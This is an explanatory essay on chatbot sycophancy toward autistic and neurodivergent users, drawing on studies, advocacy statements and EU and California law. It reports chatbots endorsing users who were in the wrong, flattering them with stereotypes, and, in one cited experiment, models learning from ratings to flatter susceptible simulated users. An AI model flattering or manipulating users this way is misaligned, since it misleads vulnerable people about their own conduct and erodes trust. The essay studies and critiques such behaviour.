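Reducing a chatbot's flattery can harm the people it was meant to help if they switch to a more flattering one. In a hypothetical example, a company cuts the rate at which its chatbot endorses users who were in the wrong from 50 to 20 per cent, and 30 per cent of its users move to a rival that endorses them 60 per cent of the time. The average rate across all the original users falls to 32 per cent, but those who left, who may well be the people who find criticism most painful, now receive more flattery than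 before.

### Adapting to a diagnosis

A chatbot that adapts well to the woman's autism might answer:

"Asking for the report was reasonable. But many people see copying in a manager as reporting someone, even if you only meant to keep the manager informed. It's an unwritten rule, and your colleague probably assumed you knew it. If you didn't mean to report him, you could tell him so."

Both answers reach much the same verdict, but the second explains a rule that the first leaves unstated. Explaining such rules is the best reason to adapt answers to the user. The job coach who reviewed GPT-4's advice to autistic workers complained that it assumed a neurotypical reader.

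A chatbot that adapts badly might say, "Autistic people are honest and direct, and he misread you. It may be best to avoid him for now." This flatters her with a stereotype and steers her away from the conversation that could end the quarrel. The main objection to adapting is that models can't learn enough about a person from a diagnosis and may rely on such stereotypes instead, as they did when they advised autistic users to stay at home.

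Telling a model about a diagnosis is also not enough to get better advice. In tests by Gupta and Buryi, models reduced their encouragement of masking only when they were explicitly told not to recommend it. In the same instructions, Gupta and Buryi told models to briefly acknowledge the user's experience before giving advice. Validation quality rose from 1.88 to 2.76 for Claude and from 1.70 to 3.31 for GPT-5 on a scale from 0 to 4, but language models did the scoring, not neurodivergent people.

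Better validation can still lead a chatbot to take sides. One of the adapted answers, to a user whose boss kept telling them to "read the room", included the line "That's a them problem, not a you problem." The paper abridges the answer, so the exact problem is unclear. But the boss may have had a point, and the model had only the user's account. The instructions also discouraged clarifying questions when the user had given enough information to proceed. In the email quarrel, asking whether she had asked her colleague privately could change the verdict.

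Stored information about users can make models more agreeable too. In *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, 38 American students used a chatbot for two weeks, and several models then gave personal advice with and without a memory profile of each student. The profile increased overly agreeable advice by 45 per cent in Gemini 2.5 Pro, 33 per cent in Claude Sonnet 4 and 16 per cent in GPT-4.1 mini. It made no significant difference in GPT-5.1, so personal information doesn't necessarily have this effect. A diagnosis is only a small part of such a profile, but a chatbot that remembers a diagnosis will usually remember many other details about the user.

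Inferring a diagnosis from how someone writes is harder to defend than using one they have disclosed. It could help people who don't know they are autistic or would rather not say so, but it would often be wrong. Suppose a detector recognises 80 per cent of autistic users and mistakenly flags 5 per cent of everyone else. If 1 user in 127 is autistic, about eight in nine of the people it flags are not autistic.

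A correct guess can also do harm. *Are we writing an advice column for Spock here?* cites earlier interviews in which some autistic people feared that a data leak would reveal what they had told a chatbot about their autism. They could choose not to tell it, but the woman loses that choice if her employer's chatbot labels her autistic because of how she describes a quarrel. A company could avoid the problem by asking every user whether they want the chatbot to explain unwritten social rules, without needing to know why.

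### Letting users choose

If the woman has chosen a direct, cool tone, the chatbot might reply: "Asking for the report was fine. Copying in your manager was probably a mistake. Apologise for that part." If she prefers warmth, it might first say that it hurts when someone stops speaking to you, and then make the same points more gently.

Neurodivergent people want different things from chatbots, so it makes sense to let them choose how a chatbot behaves. In the survey about negative self-talk, for example, autistic adults disagreed about how human a chatbot should sound. In *From Fixed to Flexible* (2026), people used sliders to adjust a chatbot's personality. Most were satisfied, but they asked to move several sliders at once. Seven suggested ready-made personalities, such as a "business coach", that they could then fine-tune. Participants also proposed labels such as "Blunt Expert" so they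 could anticipate how the chatbot would behave, which could especially help autistic people who struggle with uncertainty.

People can turn up a chatbot's flattery, sometimes without meaning to. *Too Nice to Tell the Truth* (2026) gave 13 small, freely available models personas that ranged from disagreeable to agreeable. Agreeable personas were much more likely to validate users' opinions in some models, such as Llama 3.1 8B, but the effect was much weaker in others, such as GPT-OSS 20B. A slider labelled "warmth" could therefore make a chatbot more sycophantic, though the differences between models suggest that this isn't inevitable.

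Developers can test whether a chatbot's warmth slider also changes its judgments by asking about the same quarrels at every setting and counting how often the verdict changes. For example, the chatbot might say that copying a manager into an email was a mistake when warmth is low, but not when it is high.

A setting for challenge is more difficult because it is meant to change how often the chatbot objects. It could reasonably make the chatbot volunteer less criticism when someone only wants to complain about their day. But the woman asked whether she was wrong, so the chatbot should tell her what it would tell anyone else.

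On present evidence, the best design combines parts of these policies. The chatbot would give everyone equally honest assessments, and users could choose its tone and how much it explains without having to mention a diagnosis. This design would be worthwhile even if autistic people are no more susceptible to flattery than others. Users could still switch to a more flattering chatbot, but being able to choose the tone might give them less reason to.

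### Which design measures have evidence?

Most of the measures that researchers recommend have little or no evidence from neurodivergent users.

| Measure | Evidence from other or general samples | Evidence from neurodivergent people |
|---|---|---|
| Separate comfort from judgement | No known test of this alone | Proposed only |
| State the other person's view | Indirect, from a three-week experiment | No known test |
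| Use direct, specific wording | A trial limited to neurotypical adults | Preferences of 11 autistic workers |
| Explain that the chatbot tends to agree | An experiment with 2,610 adults | No separate results |
| Add deliberate pauses | Research on other decisions made with AI | Proposed only |

Ma and colleagues propose separating emotional validation from factual verification. Their chatbot would detect high-stakes questions, for example about medicine or conspiracies, and switch from mirroring the user to checking facts. But a quarrel at work might not trigger the switch, and someone in distress could experience a sudden change of tone as rejection. A simpler approach is to offer comfort and check facts in every answer, as long as the comfort concerns the user's feelings and not their conduct. For example, if a user copied in her manager during a quarrel, "That sounds upsetting" leaves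 open whether she was right to do so, while "Anyone would have done the same" endorses her decision.

A chatbot could also describe how the quarrel may have looked to the colleague. In the three-week experiment by Ibrahim and colleagues, the neutral chatbot presented several perspectives without agreeing or disagreeing, and its users were more satisfied with other people afterward than users of the sycophantic chatbot were. But the neutral chatbot also avoided praise, so the difference may not be due to the perspectives. A chatbot should offer the colleague's view only as a possibility, since all its information about him comes from her.

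Autistic people already hear a lot about how they come across to others, so Ma and colleagues want other people to receive explanations of autistic communication too. They suggest attaching notes to an autistic person's messages, for example to say that directness indicates honesty rather than aggression. *NeuroWise* (2026) applies a similar idea to a practice conversation with Alex, a simulated autistic character. The user has disrupted Alex's Friday pizza night by bringing home Thai food, and an "Interpreter" feature is meant to help the user understand Alex. With real people, such explanations may be wrong. If the woman copied in her manager because she was angry, a note describing her email as merely honest would flatter her and mislead her colleague.

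Most of the autistic workers in the study by Jang and colleagues liked GPT-4's structured answers, which gives some support for direct wording. The woman would have to guess what went wrong if a chatbot said "Think about how your message came across", but not if it said "copying in your manager may have looked like a complaint". *Mind the Style* (2026), a larger trial with 470 participants, compared direct and friendly versions of a chatbot. To reduce confounding, it excluded anyone who reported neurodiversity or dyslexia, so its results don't show which version would work better for neurodivergent people.

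Warning people about sycophancy has done poorly in the best test so far. Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, had 2,610 people discuss a real conflict with a sycophantic version of GPT-4o. One group saw no label during the conversation, and another saw a banner saying that the chatbot was AI. Two other groups saw banners adding that it might agree with them even when they were wrong, and one of these banners also mentioned harm to relationships and well-being.

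The stronger banners lowered trust in the chatbot's morals by 0.16 to 0.18 standard deviations, and people also found it less objective. But they felt just as understood and cared for. The banners did not significantly reduce people's conviction that they had been in the right, or increase their willingness to make amends. Given the margins of error, the banners could have reduced that conviction by up to about 0.2 standard deviations, which is only about a third of the effect of endorsement in Cheng's earlier live chat.

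The researchers suggest that people may not feel a general warning applies to them. A chatbot could give the woman a more specific one, telling her that it has only her account of the quarrel, that it tends to side with whoever it is talking to, and that she could try describing the quarrel as her colleague would. Nobody has tested whether this works better than a general warning.

Ma and colleagues also recommend "beneficial friction", meaning small obstacles that make people think before they rely on an answer. They would require users to outline a task before the chatbot starts on it, citing research that suggests such steps can reduce overreliance on AI. But an autistic person or someone with ADHD who uses a chatbot because they can't get started may need help with the outline itself. A pause before a consequential action would be less of a barrier. The chatbot could help the woman draft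 an angry reply at once, then ask how her colleague might read it before she sends it.

### Protection, validation and the case against chatbots

A company can respond to warning signs in anyone's behaviour rather than restrict its chatbot for all autistic adults. The sheer number of messages Jacob Irwin sent was a reason to step in, whether or not he was autistic. Some autistic adults might welcome extra protection, such as time limits or answers without praise, but imposing it because of a diagnosis would treat them like children. In the disclosure study, autistic people called cautious advice infantilising.

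Other people worry about losing validation. Someone who has heard for years that every misunderstanding was their fault may assume they were wrong. When a chatbot tells the woman that asking for a late report was reasonable, it may correct a false belief. A chatbot that criticised everyone more would reinforce that belief.

Developers need to count unfair criticism as well as unearned approval. If 100 users were in the right and 100 were in the wrong, a chatbot that sided with 95 of the first group and 40 of the second would misjudge 45 people. A stricter chatbot that sided with 60 and 10 would misjudge 50. The stricter one would look much better on a sycophancy test that included only people who were in the wrong, but it would wrongly blame 40 people instead of five.

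Autistics for Autistics (A4A Ontario), a Canadian organisation run by autistic people, rejects chatbots in therapy altogether (*Canada's Autistic Self-advocacy Organization Opposes AI Chatbots (Agents) in Autism Therapy*, 2026). Its board writes that therapists now use AI agents with children as young as three while watching from another room. The organisation also opposes AI toys, friendships and relationships, because "People need people".

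Making chatbots less sycophantic would not answer this objection. *TD-DPO* (2026) describes a training method meant to reduce sycophancy in conversations about autism intervention. Even if it succeeded fully, a child could still spend the session with a machine instead of a person. The statement gives no evidence on how often this happens or how the children fare. The board describes itself as the first autistic-led organisation to take such a position. Many autistic ChatGPT users plainly disagree with the board's broader view of AI, but most of them are adults who chose to use a chatbot, unlike a three-year-old in therapy.

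Researchers also worry that chatbots could harm social skills. Neuroscience News' *AI Chatbots May Hinder Social Skills in Neurodiverse Individuals* reports that Andrew Franze, a psychology student at the University of South Australia, and his colleagues see a "generally servile quality" in some chatbots. Franze considers these conversations bad practice for dealing with people because users meet no opposing view and can pause or leave whenever they like. *Can Generative AI Chatbots Emulate Human Connection?* similarly suggests that the people most drawn to companion chatbots may be those whose social skills would suffer most.

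These are hypotheses, and Franze's team set out theirs in a letter without new data. Three weeks with a sycophantic chatbot did not reduce the time people spent with others, but that may be too short for skills to decline. Franze's team complains that chatbot users never meet disagreement and that they can pause the conversation. The first complaint is a good reason to make chatbots less servile, but being able to pause is valuable to people who find live conversation exhausting.

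### What the law prohibits

Since 2 February 2025, Article 5 of the European Union's AI Act has banned AI systems that exploit people's vulnerabilities due to age, disability or social or economic situation. The ban applies only if the system also has the aim or effect of materially distorting someone's behaviour in a way that causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. Regulators can fine companies up to €35 million or 7 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

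An app that identified users with intellectual disabilities and flattered them into spending their savings would probably breach the ban. A chatbot that mistakenly told the woman she had done nothing wrong probably would not, because one bad answer about an email is unlikely to cause significant harm. The case is harder if a model learns from users' ratings to flatter the people who respond to it, as happened with simulated users in the experiments by Williams, Carroll and colleagues. Lack of intent alone would not exempt the company, but a regulator would have to show that the model exploited a vulnerability due to disability. A regulator might be able to show this for one badly harmed person, but no experiment has shown that autistic people in general are more vulnerable to flattery.

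California regulates companion chatbots more specifically. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025), in force since January 2026, covers chatbots that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over several conversations. It exempts those used only for purposes such as customer service. Among other things, a company must clearly disclose that its chatbot isn't human if a reasonable person would be misled into thinking it was, and must have a protocol for preventing content about suicide and self-harm. People injured by a violation can sue for their actual losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater. The law doesn't mention disability or flattery, so a chatbot could take the woman's side in every quarrel without breaching it.

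A second California law, signed on 10 September 2026, does restrict flattery, but it is meant for children. It replaces the earlier law's rules for minors and takes effect on 1 January 2027, with most of the new duties starting that July (Eichen and Leong, *Adam's Law*, 2026). Companies that let under-18s use their companion chatbots will then have to take reasonable measures to prevent "excessive praise or flattery that is disproportionate to the context", according to the text in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026). They must also take reasonable measures to stop chatbots from claiming a special understanding of a child, or discouraging a child from taking safety concerns to an appropriate adult. A company would breach the law if it made no serious attempt to prevent excessive flattery, but not necessarily if its chatbot gave a single gushing reply.

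The final law mentions only praise and flattery, so it may miss the kind of sycophancy that matters most. A court might decide that these don't include calmly telling a teenager they were right to stop speaking to a friend, yet in Cheng's experiments endorsement changed people's judgement whether or not the tone was warm. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1119* (2026), an analysis of the June draft, shows that lawmakers considered a rule against "excessively sycophantic" replies. The draft defined these as validating users' preferences or desires, with the purpose or main effect of keeping them engaged, to an extent likely to impair their autonomy.

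The law could still affect adults, because companies that don't determine their users' ages must give everyone the protections meant for children. Eichen and Leong expect the law to cover some general-purpose chatbots, so an autistic adult might receive less flattery without disclosing anything.

It is less clear how well the law will protect autistic children. Before releasing a new chatbot, companies must assess the risk of several kinds of harm, including severe psychological harm that is foreseeable "to a reasonable child". A company could take this to mean an average child, and so overlook harm that mainly affects autistic children.
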